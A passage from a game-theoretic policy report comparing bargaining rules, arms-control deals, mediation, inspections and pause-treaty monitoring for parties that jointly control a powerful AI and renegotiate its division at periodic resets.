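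If A's chance of winning rises to 0.6, the threat payoffs become 60 and 40. B would now settle for 16 units, worth 40 to it, so A's ideal is to get the other 84, worth about 92. A would settle for 36 units, so B's ideal is to get the other 64, worth 80. The table shows how many units each rule gives A, and how much equally able parties would spend before a reset if they knew which rule they would use. Spending is measured on the same scale as value. These figures are this report's own calculations, not the paper's.

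| Rule | A's units if its chance of winning is 0.6 | Spending by each equal party | Value each equal party keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 64 | 25 | 46 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61 | 19 | 52 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58 | 14 | 56 |

Split-the-surplus rewards A most because it depends directly on the threat payoffs, which are now 20 apart. Equal sacrifice depends only on the gap between the ideal payoffs, which is about 12. A's extra strength reduced the smallest share B would accept from 25 units to 16, which added 9 units to the most A could hope for. But A could already hope for 75 units, so another 9 are worth only about 5 to it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses both kinds of payoff and falls in between.

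Anbarci and colleagues prove that the three rules rank in this order whenever the parties have the same resources and each rule leads to a single, equal level of arming. Equal parties get half the land under every rule, so their guns gain them nothing. Both are best off under equal sacrifice because they build the fewest guns under that rule.

The proof does not cover Nash's own rule, which maximises the product of the parties' gains and is harder to analyse when returns diminish. In simulations by Anbarci and colleagues, Nash's rule behaved much like the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. It would also give A about 61 units in the example.

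### Where equal sacrifice loses its advantage

Parties that differ greatly may disagree about which rule is best, because one of them may gain enough extra land under a rule that rewards guns to outweigh the cost of building more. Anbarci and colleagues tested unequal parties numerically and found that equal sacrifice was better for both unless the differences were substantial. Neither of the other rules was ever best for both. They also found no rule that both parties preferred when the disputed land mattered little to them.

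The ranking depends on diminishing returns, which is a more serious limit for a jointly controlled AI. In the main 100-unit example, every unit is worth the same to whoever receives it. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that all symmetric bargaining rules of this kind then give the same division. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and a breakdown destroys 40 units, the threat payoffs are 36 for A and 24 for B, and the ideal payoffs are 76 and 64. A's payoff is 12 units higher than B's in both cases, so all three rules give A 56 units and B 44.

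Equal sacrifice would therefore help parties that value their first medicines and power stations much more than their last. It would do little for parties that always want more influence over the AI's goals. Those parties can reduce their spending only by choosing a smaller power weight, so that less of the division depends on strength.

### When trade makes arms unnecessary

Some rules can remove the incentive to arm if the parties need each other enough. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, add trade to the model. Two countries each use part of their supply of a resource, such as oil or water, to build guns, then pool the rest. If they settle, each uses its share of the pool to make a different product, and they trade. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pool but has nobody to trade with.

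The result depends on how much half the pool is worth with trade, compared with the whole pool without trade. The table shows the fraction of its resources that each country would spend on guns, calculated here from the paper's model. A country that expected a war would spend half of its resources on guns.

| Value of half the pool with trade | Split-the-surplus | Nash's rule | Equal sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
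| 0.7 times the whole pool without trade | 41% | 37% | 31% |
| 1.3 times | 0 or 28% | 12% | 0 |
| 8 times | 6% | 0.3% | 0 |

When half the pool with trade is worth more than all of it without trade, each country would rather leave its partner enough to be worth trading with than take everything. Each country's ideal division doesn't depend on who would win a war, so under the equal-sacrifice rule guns don't affect the division and neither country builds any.

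Split-the-surplus can lead to two outcomes in the second row: neither side arms, or both do. If B has no guns, A could take nearly the whole pool by building a few, but it would then lose most of its trade, so it prefers to stay unarmed. If B is armed, A gains by arming too. The unarmed outcome disappears when the gains from trade are very large, because the rule then leaves an unarmed B with a useful share, so A can arm, take more than half and still have someone to trade with.

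Nash's rule always leads to some arming, though very little in the last row. A country that expected large gains from trade would have little reason to insist on equal sacrifice instead.

For a jointly controlled AI, these gains would have to come from what the parties do with their shares. The gains could be large if A used the AI to design medicines and only B had the factories and hospitals to produce and test them. They would shrink if the AI could also build factories for A, because A would no longer need B. A more capable AI could therefore weaken this reason for not building arms.

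### Norms against threats

Governments often condemn threats while continuing to arm. Anbarci and colleagues give the example of Japan, which has "self-defense" forces although its constitution renounces war and military forces. They leave open whether such statements are hypocritical, but argue that the statements can be useful even if they are. If diplomats keep saying that threats are no basis for a settlement, they help maintain an expectation that strength alone will not settle disputes. Weapons then gain their owners less, so governments build fewer of them.

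Garfinkel and colleagues suggest that a norm of this kind has discouraged countries from changing borders by force since the Second World War, and has arguably reduced both arming and wars. They expect arms to carry more weight in settlements between countries with a long history of war, and less between countries with a history of cooperation. They offer no test that separates the norm's effects from those of other changes in the period, such as nuclear weapons and new alliances.

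The parties could also put part of the AI's value beyond dispute. If each were guaranteed to keep 20 units even after a breakdown, they would compete over only the other 60. With the same power weight of 0.6, each would then spend 9 units instead of 15. Garfinkel and colleagues call this kind of protection "governance" and give courts and the European Union as examples.

They also find that parties acting separately will spend too little on protection, because each pays the full cost of its own contribution but the other shares the benefit. Parties also spend less on protection when there is a strong norm against threats, because they expect to arm less and so have less to gain from it.

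### The CoCo value and the price of a threat

The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is a modern version of the approach that rewards threats in full. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, obtain it by separating a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the parties act as a team and divide the largest total they can produce equally. In the competitive part, each tries to do as well as possible compared with the other, and what one gains the other loses. A party's CoCo value is the sum of the two results:

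$$\text{A's CoCo value} = \frac{\text{largest total}}{2} + \frac{\text{A's lead over B in the competitive part}}{2}$$

Suppose A can destroy 20 of B's units in a breakdown, leaving A with 30 and B with 10. The cooperative part gives A 50 units and the competitive part adds 10, so A gets 60, as it does under Nash's rule. Kalai and Kalai show that this match holds whenever two parties can transfer value freely, because the main solutions that let them choose their threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi and Selten, then all give the same answer.

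The parties can apply the rule without fighting. As *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) explains, they take the actions that produce the largest total, and one then pays the other whatever the competitive part requires. For more than two parties, Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2021) gives a foundation for a related value that also counts each party's ability to threaten the others.

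The CoCo value makes it profitable to invent new ways to do harm. Diffractor's post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives a simple example. If a party acquires a weapon that costs nothing to use, and its rival would pay $1,000 to avoid being attacked, the CoCo value awards the party an extra $500.

Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that more options can never leave a party worse off. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, is a counterexample. A sensible opponent will swerve to avoid a car that cannot turn, but if that car's driver gains the ability to turn, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time.

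The post suggests that a threat should count only if the party would really carry it out after the talks failed, given what the other party was doing. Under this test, A could not gain from a weapon that it would have no reason to use. But many pairs of actions usually pass the test, and the post offers no satisfactory way to choose among them. A commenter also objects that parties can commit in advance, so a threat that looks irrational may still be real. For example, a party could set up an automatic system that would destroy data centres if the talks failed.

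### The ROSE value

A later proposal, the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"), goes further. It averages the outcomes of two imaginary negotiations, one in which A moves first and one in which B does. The first party chooses an action, assuming that the other would respond in its own interest. It gives the other party just enough to choose the response that produces the largest total instead, and keeps the rest. The second party can then propose an even better joint plan and keep whatever remains, as long as it guarantees the first party what it had already secured.

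In the simplest case, B alone decides how to use the AI, and A can only offer payment. B has three options in this illustration.

| How B uses the AI | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| For itself | 10 | 40 |
| For both parties | 60 | 20 |
| Against A | −50 | 30 |

Under the ROSE value, A pays B 20 units to use the AI for both of them, and each ends up with 40. B could have had 40 by using the AI for itself, so it loses nothing by agreeing. B's option to attack A makes no difference, because B would never choose it for its own sake. Under the CoCo value, B would get 55 units if it could not attack and all 80 if it could.

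In this one-sided setting, a short list of assumptions singles out the ROSE value. Each party must get at least what it can secure alone, the parties must not waste any value, and adding a duplicate of an existing option must not change the result. B must never lose by gaining options, and a weapon that B has no reason to use must not affect the result. Nobody has shown that similarly natural assumptions single out the ROSE value when both parties can act.

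Under the ROSE value, a party gains nothing from a weapon that would do the same damage whatever the other party did, because the weapon lowers the total by as much as it lowers the other party's fallback. A party can still gain from a threat that depends on the other party's response. Suppose B has only the first two options, and A gains the ability to ruin B whenever B uses the AI for itself. B's best fallback is then to use the AI for both parties, which gives B 20. A's ROSE value rises from 40 to 50, while its CoCo value would rise from 25 to 60.

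At a reset, the most important threats would be of the second kind. A party that threatens to destroy data centres unless its rival accepts new shares promises to do no harm if the rival agrees. The ROSE value would reduce, but not remove, the reward for such a threat. It would still reward a party for building a separate AI that it could actually use, much as Gauthier's proviso would. If the parties cannot pay each other, the ROSE value can give several answers, and they would have to bargain over which to choose.

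### A rule that keeps both parties in

The main objection to ignoring threats is that a party can leave. If A and B each had a fixed share of 50 units and no arms, either could build a very small force and take the 60 units that would survive a breakdown instead of accepting its 50.

The temptation to arm disappears if a breakdown would destroy at least half the value. Garfinkel and colleagues find that complete disarmament with equal shares can last only under this condition. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, they call a society disarmed in this way "cross-my-heart", because its members need only give their word.

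When a breakdown would destroy less, the parties can let their shares follow strength just enough to keep the winner of a possible fight from leaving. Under the rule that Garfinkel and colleagues use, with a power weight of $w$ and a chance of winning of $p$, A's share of the 100 units is

$$50 + 100w(p - 0.5)$$

Leaving would give A $60p$ units. It is most attractive compared with staying when A is certain to win, so the rule needs to satisfy only one condition:

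$$50 + 50w \geq 60, \quad \text{or} \quad w \geq 0.2$$

We calculated the figure of 0.2 for this report by applying the published rule to the example. In the table, we check it at different levels of strength.

| A's chance of winning | A's payoff from leaving | Fixed equal shares | Power weight 0.2 | Nash's rule (power weight 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 65 |
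| 0.9 | 54 | 50 | 58 | 74 |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 80 |

With a power weight of 0.2, two equal parties each spend 5 units before the reset. Together they waste 10 units, compared with 30 under Nash's rule, so each keeps 45 instead of 35. Neither party can do better by leaving, however strong it becomes.

The rule can also disregard weapons that only hurt the other party. Under Nash's rule, a weapon that could destroy 20 of B's units would raise A's share from 50 to 60. But A would still get only 30 from a breakdown, so it would have no reason to reject a share of 50, and the parties do not have to reward the weapon to keep A in the agreement.

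An even smaller power weight is enough if a party can gain strength only by spending units on it. Garfinkel and colleagues' formula gives a weight of about 0.02 when a breakdown destroys 40 per cent of the value. Each party would then spend about half a unit, the same amount needed to deter an attack under fixed equal shares. But the smaller weight does not protect against strength that a party acquires for other reasons. If ordinary economic growth or a new data centre raised A's chance of winning to 0.9, the rule would give A only 50.8 units, but A would get 54 by leaving.

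The parties could instead keep equal shares and make an exception only when one of them could get more by leaving. Ray and Vohra (2024) analyse bargaining in which groups' threats limit the possible agreements in this way but are not the starting point for dividing the gains. In the example, A would get 54 units when its chance of winning was 0.9 and 50 whenever its chance was below five in six. The parties would waste very little, but they might never settle on a stable level of arms, as happens in Jackson and Morelli's model.

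### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The power weight of 0.2 depends on the parties knowing how much a breakdown would destroy. If they expect a loss of 40 units but the true loss would be 20, a party with more than a two-in-three chance of winning would do better by leaving. The parties can guard against this by choosing a larger weight, but they then waste more.

| Units a breakdown would destroy | Smallest power weight that keeps both parties in | Total waste | Waste under Nash's rule |
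|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 40 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 30 | 40 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 20 | 35 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 or more | 0 | 0 | 25 or less |

The saving is small when a breakdown would do little damage, because a party sure to win could then take nearly everything, and the rule has to give it as much. Two cautious parties that thought the loss from a breakdown could be anywhere from 20 to 40 units would choose a weight of 0.6 and waste 30 units.

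The calculation also assumes that the shares would be equal if strength did not count. If the parties had instead agreed to start from 40 units for A and 60 for B, A would gain more by leaving. The smallest safe power weight would rise to one third, and the waste to about 17 units.

More parties also make the problem harder. With three equal parties, each begins with about 33 units but could win 60 by defeating both of the others, so the weight must be at least 0.4. At that weight, the parties would waste about 27 units, compared with 40 under the ordinary rule. Five parties would need a weight of 0.5 and would waste 40 units instead of 48. Like the earlier figures for several parties, these figures assume that everyone would fight alone.

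To apply any of these rules, the parties must also agree on $p$. If A claims a 0.9 chance of winning and B thinks it is 0.6, they will be 6 units apart with a weight of 0.2 and 18 units apart under Nash's rule. A smaller weight reduces the disagreement, but the parties would still need some way to inspect each other's capabilities.

### Why a stronger party would accept the rule on the day

A party may dislike a rule chosen years earlier if it has since grown strong. Anbarci and colleagues assume that both parties follow the rule they expected, and Garfinkel and colleagues take the norm behind it as given. Neither group explains why a party would not demand something better at the reset.

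Suppose A enters the renegotiation with a 0.9 chance of winning. The rule with a weight of 0.2 gives A 58 units, but A could point out that Nash's rule would give it 74. Whether B has to take this objection seriously depends on what happens if they cannot agree. If the AI stops working until they sign new terms, A can cause a breakdown by refusing to sign. The parties then bargain from outside options of 54 and 6, and A has a strong case for 74.

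The treaty could instead provide that the AI will continue to operate, with shares set by the formula, unless both parties agree otherwise. If the talks failed, A would get 58 units and B would get 42. A could still threaten to leave, but it would lose 4 units by leaving, so B could reasonably refuse to make concessions to prevent it. For this to work, the formula would have to take effect automatically, in the AI's operation as well as on paper, and A would have to be unable to block it. If A hosted the data centres, B might doubt that A was unable to block the formula.

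Even an automatic rule may fail if A's lead is temporary. Suppose the AI will produce 50 units before the next reset and 50 after it, and A expects B to catch up by then. Under the rule, A would get 29 units now and 25 after the reset, less the 2.5 it would use to prepare, for a total of 51.5. If a war now would eliminate the loser and destroy 40 per cent of the value in both periods, A could expect 54 from fighting. The parties would need a power weight of about 0.53 to keep A from fighting, and they would waste about 27 units, almost as much as under Nash's rule.

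Garfinkel and Syropoulos suggest that equal sacrifice and Nash's rule could make peace easier to sustain over several periods than split-the-surplus does, but their model covers only one period.

A rule that gives threats less weight is easier to adopt than to defend later, because parties of similar strength all gain by reducing the reward for arming. This remains true when one party has a moderate advantage. Suppose A can build threat capacity at half of B's cost. After its spending, A would keep about 47 units under Nash's rule and about 49 with a power weight of 0.2, so it would still prefer the smaller weight. At a quarter of B's cost, A would keep about 58 units under Nash's rule and 53 with the smaller weight, so it would prefer Nash's rule. In this example, A's preference switches when its cost falls below about 41 per cent of B's.

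The parties therefore have reason to choose the rule early, while no one expects to be far ahead. A party that already has a large and lasting advantage would want compensation for accepting a small power weight. If A's costs were a quarter of B's, A would need about 6 extra units. B could give A these units and still gain, since its own position would improve from about 22 units to 41.

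## Agreeing not to build, and checking it

The parties have some reason to build threat capacity even if the division rule gives strength little weight. According to the optimistic case for a values handshake, fully rational parties could avoid this waste altogether by dividing the AI's value as though an arms race had already happened.

In the 100-unit example, two equal parties would each keep 50 units instead of 35. The same reasoning applies to unequal parties. If A can build the same capacity with half the resources B needs, they could agree immediately on the 60–40 split the contest would produce, and each would save about 13 units. If rational parties can always do this, resets waste nothing, no matter how closely the shares follow power.

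### Dividing by what each party could build

The argument comes from informal discussions of superintelligence, where people often imagine a benevolent AI meeting a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even if the benevolent AI could win a war, it would do better to merge with its rival and make paperclips with half of the resources the war would have destroyed.

A sceptic can object that the paperclip maximiser now has a reason to make itself harder to defeat. It would build defences or weapons until its opponent preferred offering it better merger terms to fighting, and an arms race would follow. Defenders reply that it need not build anything, because the bargain would already reflect what each AI could build.

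Defenders also describe how the merger could work. The two AIs agree on the design of a joint AI and build it where both can watch. They hand over their resources gradually, in steps that would put either AI at a disadvantage if it cheated, and then shut themselves down.

One difficulty is bluffing. An inspector can count existing missiles but not those a party only claims it could make. A party can also fake its existing strength. Proof of good faith may not help, since an AI clever enough to prove it is rational may also be able to forge that proof.

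Some advantages also disappear when their owner reveals them. Suppose A has found a secret way into B's computer systems and demands a larger share because of it. B asks for proof, but the proof would let B fix the weakness. Defenders suggest that B could promise A a larger share if an agreed check confirmed the claim. But B would learn something just from hearing that A had an advantage. The check would also need a judge with access to both parties' secrets and enough power to enforce the result, so the parties might have to create something like the merged AI before they could start bargaining. A's secret might also be a way to break such promises.

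A party that is growing stronger can also prolong the talks. If A's chance of prevailing after a breakdown rises by 5 percentage points a year, each year of delay adds 3 units to its share under Nash's rule. A reset date limits the delay only if something happens on that date even if the parties haven't agreed.

Defenders accept that people know almost nothing about how very capable AIs would bargain, but they are confident that such AIs would find a way to avoid a loss that both can foresee. States and companies have less reason for that confidence. They also do not shut themselves down after a reset, so a party given a larger share for a weapon it did not build can still build it afterwards.

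### Paying a party not to build

Political scientists have studied this problem in negotiations over nuclear weapons. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models two states that bargain repeatedly. One could pay to become stronger, and the other can offer it concessions in return for not building. Spaniel finds that such agreements can last, because the state making the concessions knows that its rival will start building if the concessions stop.

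A version of the 100-unit example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose the AI is worth 100 units at every reset, and the parties value each reset at 90 per cent of the one before. Only B can build a new weapon. B would give up 45 units once to build it, and its share would rise from 50 to 60 from the next reset onwards. The extra 10 units at every later reset are worth 90 units today, so B will build the weapon if A does nothing.

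A can instead give B 55 units at every reset for as long as B does not build. The extra 5 units each time are worth 50 today. B has no reason to cheat, because taking the first payment and then building the weapon would also gain it 50 (5 − 45 + 90). A gives up 50 units instead of 90. A also has no reason to stop paying, because it would save 5 units once and then lose 5 more at every later reset than if it had kept paying.

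The concession depends on how much the weapon would cost:

| Cost of the weapon to B | What B does without a concession | Smallest concession that prevents building, per reset |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | builds | 9 |
| 45 | builds | 5 |
| 81 | builds | 1 |
| 90 or more | does not build | 0 |

Spaniel finds two cases in which the stronger state need not concede anything. The last row illustrates one. In the other, the stronger state can credibly threaten a preventive war. Suppose A could expect 30 units per reset from an immediate breakdown. If B's weapon would raise B's share above about 72 units, A would do better to break the agreement than to let B finish, so B foresees this and does not build. Concessions matter between these two cases, when B would gain from building but A would not lose enough to fight over it.

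B therefore benefits most from a weapon that it could afford but would rather not pay for. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) points out that a state that could build too cheaply would gain so much bargaining power that its rival would no longer want to buy it off. In Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel concludes that explaining why states build nuclear weapons requires first explaining why they failed to reach a deal.

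*Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the abstract of a Stanford FSI talk on the same work, offers one explanation, which is that a state may build because it expects to lose the ability to do so later. In the example, if B could build only before the coming reset, A would have no reason to keep compensating B afterwards, so B would want all its compensation at once. B would want 45 units if the weapon cost 45, but 60 if it cost 30, which is more than A's whole share of 50. An export control that was due to cut off B's supply of chips could in this way push B to build before the control took effect.

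Paying a party not to build weapons also rewards it for coming close to building them. Suppose a weapon would cost 81 units, and B spends 36 of them on laboratories and factories before a reset. Finishing the weapon would now cost only 45, so the concession B receives rises from 1 unit per reset to 5. The increase is worth 40 units, more than B spent. The parties have wasted 36 units that their deal should have saved, even though B built no weapon.

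Building threat capacity may help a party only up to a point. A chapter from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2018) describes a "Goldilocks zone" that a state enters when it first becomes able to produce the material for a nuclear bomb. Further progress brings smaller gains in bargaining, because a state that is very close to a bomb finds it hard to convince others that it will stop there. A party to a shared AI might meet the same distrust if it had already trained most of a rival system. The parties could entirely remove the incentive to build by basing concessions on what each could have built when they signed, though they would have to agree on what that was.

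When both parties can build, the payments largely cancel out. Two equal parties would each keep 50 units, and only the threat of a renewed contest would stop them from building. That threat works only if each party notices when the other cheats. Spaniel's model also assumes that nobody can build in secret.

### Building in secret

Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, drop that assumption. In their model, two parties each decide secretly whether to arm at a fixed cost. An armed party will probably beat an unarmed one, while equally armed parties have even chances. The parties then make demands, as in Nash's model. If the demands are incompatible, the parties fight, which destroys part of what they are dividing.

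The parties cannot avoid both arms and war in this model. If neither planned to arm, either could arm in secret and overpower the other. If both planned to arm and then always settle, either could secretly skip arming and save the money. Hidden weapons deter no one, so arming carries a risk only if some wars happen.

These numbers are invented to fit the model. Two parties divide 100 units, a war destroys 20, and arming costs 14. An armed party has a seven-in-eight chance of beating an unarmed one, so it expects 70 units from fighting an unarmed rival and 40 from fighting an armed one. Armed parties demand 70 and unarmed parties demand 30, so their demands are compatible unless both are armed. In equilibrium, each party arms with a 60 per cent probability, because when its rival arms at that rate, it expects to keep 38 units whether it arms or not. Both parties are therefore armed, and go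 to war, 36 per cent of the time.

Suppose the parties can talk before making their demands. Two parties that both admit to being armed might sometimes agree on an even split. If they managed this one time in sixteen and went on arming as often as before, the chance of war would fall to about 34 per cent. But the talks help only armed parties, who now sometimes get 50 units instead of 40. This makes arming more attractive, so the parties arm more often, until each does so 64 per cent of the time. At that rate, an armed party again has a 60 per cent chance of having to fight. The chance of war is then 0.64 × 0.6, or about 38 per cent, which is higher than without talks.

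A mediator can do better by controlling what each party learns. Each party privately reports its strength to the mediator, who then proposes a division. When only one party is armed, the mediator usually proposes 70 for the armed party and 30 for the other, but occasionally proposes 50 each. The mediator also sometimes proposes 50 each when both are armed, so an armed party offered 50 cannot tell whether its rival is armed. In the example, the rival has a one-in-three chance of being unarmed, so fighting would be worth exactly 50 on average, and the armed party accepts the offer.

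This helps the unarmed party, which sometimes gets 50 units from an armed rival instead of 30. The armed party gets no more on average than it could by fighting. The parties therefore arm less often and fight fewer wars.

| | Chance that each party arms | Chance of war | Units each party keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 60% | 36% | 38 |
| Direct talks | 64% | 38% | 37 |
| Mediator | 53% | 25% | 40 |

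The mediator must be prepared to quit, because otherwise an unarmed party could claim to be armed and collect a larger share at no risk. In the example, when both parties report that they are armed, the mediator proposes a settlement only about one time in eight and otherwise lets them fight. Meirowitz and colleagues interviewed an experienced mediator, who confirmed that a credible threat to quit matters in practice. Their results still hold if there is a small chance that the mediator cannot quit, or that the parties resume talks without a mediator.

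Meirowitz and colleagues also prove that no other institution would do better than the mediator in their model unless it had its own intelligence or money to offer the parties. This holds even though the mediator cares only about settling the current dispute and does not try to discourage arming.

The warning about direct talks applies under narrower conditions. The result, as the article states it, requires that a war destroy no more than a third of the total, so it does not cover the usual example, with its loss of 40 units. The cost of arming must also fall within a limited range, about 13 to 15 units in this illustration. The article leaves the remaining cases to appendices, one of which extends the results to parties that can choose any level of strength. Direct talks can therefore backfire, but the model does not imply that they usually do.

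### What a mediator could do at a reset

The model's lesson about information applies to a shared AI, although the model was not written for one. Before a reset, each party could report its weapons, computing power and separate AI programmes to a mediator in confidence. The mediator would then propose new shares without explaining them. A party could not infer that its rival was strong from an even split, or that its rival was weak from the rival's acceptance.

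This arrangement conflicts with another way of protecting resets, in which the AI keeps running on a preset formula whenever the talks fail. The mediator discourages false claims by threatening to let the talks collapse, but a party would risk little by exaggerating if a collapse led only to the formula. The parties to the treaty would have to choose between a safe default and a mediator whose threat to quit deterred false claims, or agree on a default that was worse for a party caught lying.

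A mediator's secrecy would also become less effective with each reset. A party that received 70 units would know that its rival had been unarmed, and could use this knowledge before the next negotiation. Meirowitz and colleagues model a single dispute, so their results do not show how much of the benefit would remain over several resets.

A treaty might also try to make breakdowns less destructive, for example by promising each party a working copy of the AI. *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2022) presents a later model in which outside interventions that indiscriminately make war less destructive increase the probability of conflict, and destructive wars become more likely when arming costs more. Giving each party a copy of the AI is not outside intervention, but it would similarly reduce what the parties stood to lose by fighting.

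### Inspections that reveal too much

The parties could instead agree to end the secrecy and let inspectors check whether any of them has built a weapon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do this, even though arms are so expensive, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it.

In their main model, one state could arm, and the other could respond by attacking or by arming itself. Under a deal, the first state receives better terms in return for not arming. Inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state would not gain from it, but they must not strengthen the inspecting state so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. If no inspection can meet both requirements, the two states cannot reach an agreement.

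Without this conflict, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. Even if one state could build a decisive weapon very quickly, a rival with perfect monitoring would notice at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. The rival would lose nothing by agreeing, and both would save the cost of arming while the deal lasted. Arms control is usually said to be rare because states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't say what stops states from removing that fear by opening up.

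How much an inspection reveals depends on what inspectors have to examine. Factories that make material for nuclear bombs are large, few and slow, so a small number of visits can verify a ban. Turning the material into bombs takes little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. States can check some limits without cooperation, such as those on warships, which are easy to count from a distance. Cyber weapons are harder to count. Inspections are also more dangerous for a secretive government than for one whose economy and politics are already open.

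By this reasoning, large data centres should be easier to inspect than AI software, because they are hard to hide and there are relatively few of them. But a data centre may also hold the trained models, research and security systems that its owner most wants to keep secret. An inspector who needed to know what a data centre was computing would have to see far more than one who only counted chips. AI's civilian value adds to the problem. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states may want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

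Resets would increase what a party could lose by allowing inspections. This follows from Coe and Vaynman's argument when applied to the 100-unit example. Suppose A's inspectors discover weaknesses that raise A's chance of prevailing after a breakdown from 0.5 to 0.6. If the shares are permanently equal, B loses nothing, because A would still get only 36 units by leaving. But if the next reset follows Nash's rule, B loses 6 units even though A has kept every promise. With a power weight of 0.2, B would lose 2 units.

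A party might therefore refuse inspections if the rule ties shares closely to power, but accept them otherwise. If both parties allowed equally revealing inspections, their losses could cancel out, but a party with more secrets or more weaknesses would still lose. The parties could forbid the use of inspection findings in setting shares, but it would be hard to stop negotiators from using what they had learned.

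Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this conflict in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They do not show that it caused every failure to reach a deal in those cases, and they expect it to vary from one weapon to another.

### When a pause leaves less time to respond

Even good inspections may become inadequate as the parties' computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI, as the United States and China do in *AI 2040*. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the later one of them secretly resumes development, the more computing power it has and the faster it advances.

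In Gan's main example, one country leads the other by six months. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is longer than the lead because the follower gets most of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. The gap in capability stays the same throughout the pause, but computing power doubles every six months, so the time needed to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

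The leader must discover a secret advance and respond within this time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race, and 3.2 for a secret advance that the other does not answer in time. If inspectors discover an advance, the countries return to the race. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as the chance of escaping detection is no more than

$$\frac{2.5 - 1.0}{3.2 - 1.0} \approx 0.68$$

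A 32 per cent chance of detection is thus enough to remove a country's incentive to cheat at the start, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The governments would need much more monitoring to make success unlikely.

Monitoring must also detect cheating faster when there is less time to respond. If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of $m$ times per month, and the other country has $w$ months to respond, deterrence requires $m$ to be at least $0.383/w$. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This limits $m$ to about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if $w$ is at least 6.9 months.

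| Months since the pause began | Months needed to catch up | Detections needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the payoff from cooperating falls below the 1.0 that each country would get from a race. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last 31.8 months, by which time too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a secret advance to succeed before both countries restarted. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not cooperate at all. A two-month delay between discovering a violation and responding to it would shorten the period of cooperation from 18.9 months to 10.9.

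These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for the example, and took the six-month lead from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. In the example, a follower that overtook the leader during the pause would still reach the most advanced level of AI second, because the leader would resume with more computing power. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

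In every version Gan tests in which a country has some time to respond at the start, it has less time two years later, so this general point is more robust than the dates. The loss is most serious for closely matched rivals. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The countries could not sustain an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they could if monitoring cost half as much.

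In the main example of Gan's model, each country expects to have half of the control over the future, whether the two cooperate or race. If the leader's share is 55 per cent, the follower gains less by cooperating and more by breaking out, and cooperation lasts only 10.8 months. At 60 per cent, it lasts 2.9 months. The model does not cover renegotiation, but a reset that gave the stronger party a larger share could have a similar effect, because the weaker party would have less to lose by cheating.

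The parties could extend their agreement by inspecting more often as time passed, or by adding benefits to it. In Gan's example, if both countries verifiably do the same amount of safety research during the pause, cooperation lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9, because the research reduces the risk of a catastrophe and so makes the pause more valuable. For a shared AI, limiting the growth of computing power would also give inspectors more time, but it would somewhat hold back medicine and industry.

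### Limits on how the shares can change

Procedural rules could reduce what a party gains from threat capacity even if inspectors don't find all of it. A treaty could cap the change in each party's share at a reset, base the shares on an average of past years, or give no credit for capacity built after signing. The calculations below extend the 100-unit example and are not from a published study.

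Suppose no reset can change a party's share by more than 5 units. Each party starts with 50 and can be sure of 45 without spending anything. Since neither will accept less than 45 on average, and there are 100 units to divide, together they can waste at most 10. Without the cap, they would waste 30 under Nash's rule. With the cap, they would probably not settle on a steady level of spending, because a party slightly ahead would gain up to the cap, and a party that expected to lose would do better to spend nothing.

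A small cap can also make a strong party leave. A party that was certain to win would get 55 units by staying and 60 by leaving. A cap of 10 would keep it in, but the parties could then waste up to 20 units. A power weight of 0.2 would also keep it in, and the parties would waste only 10.

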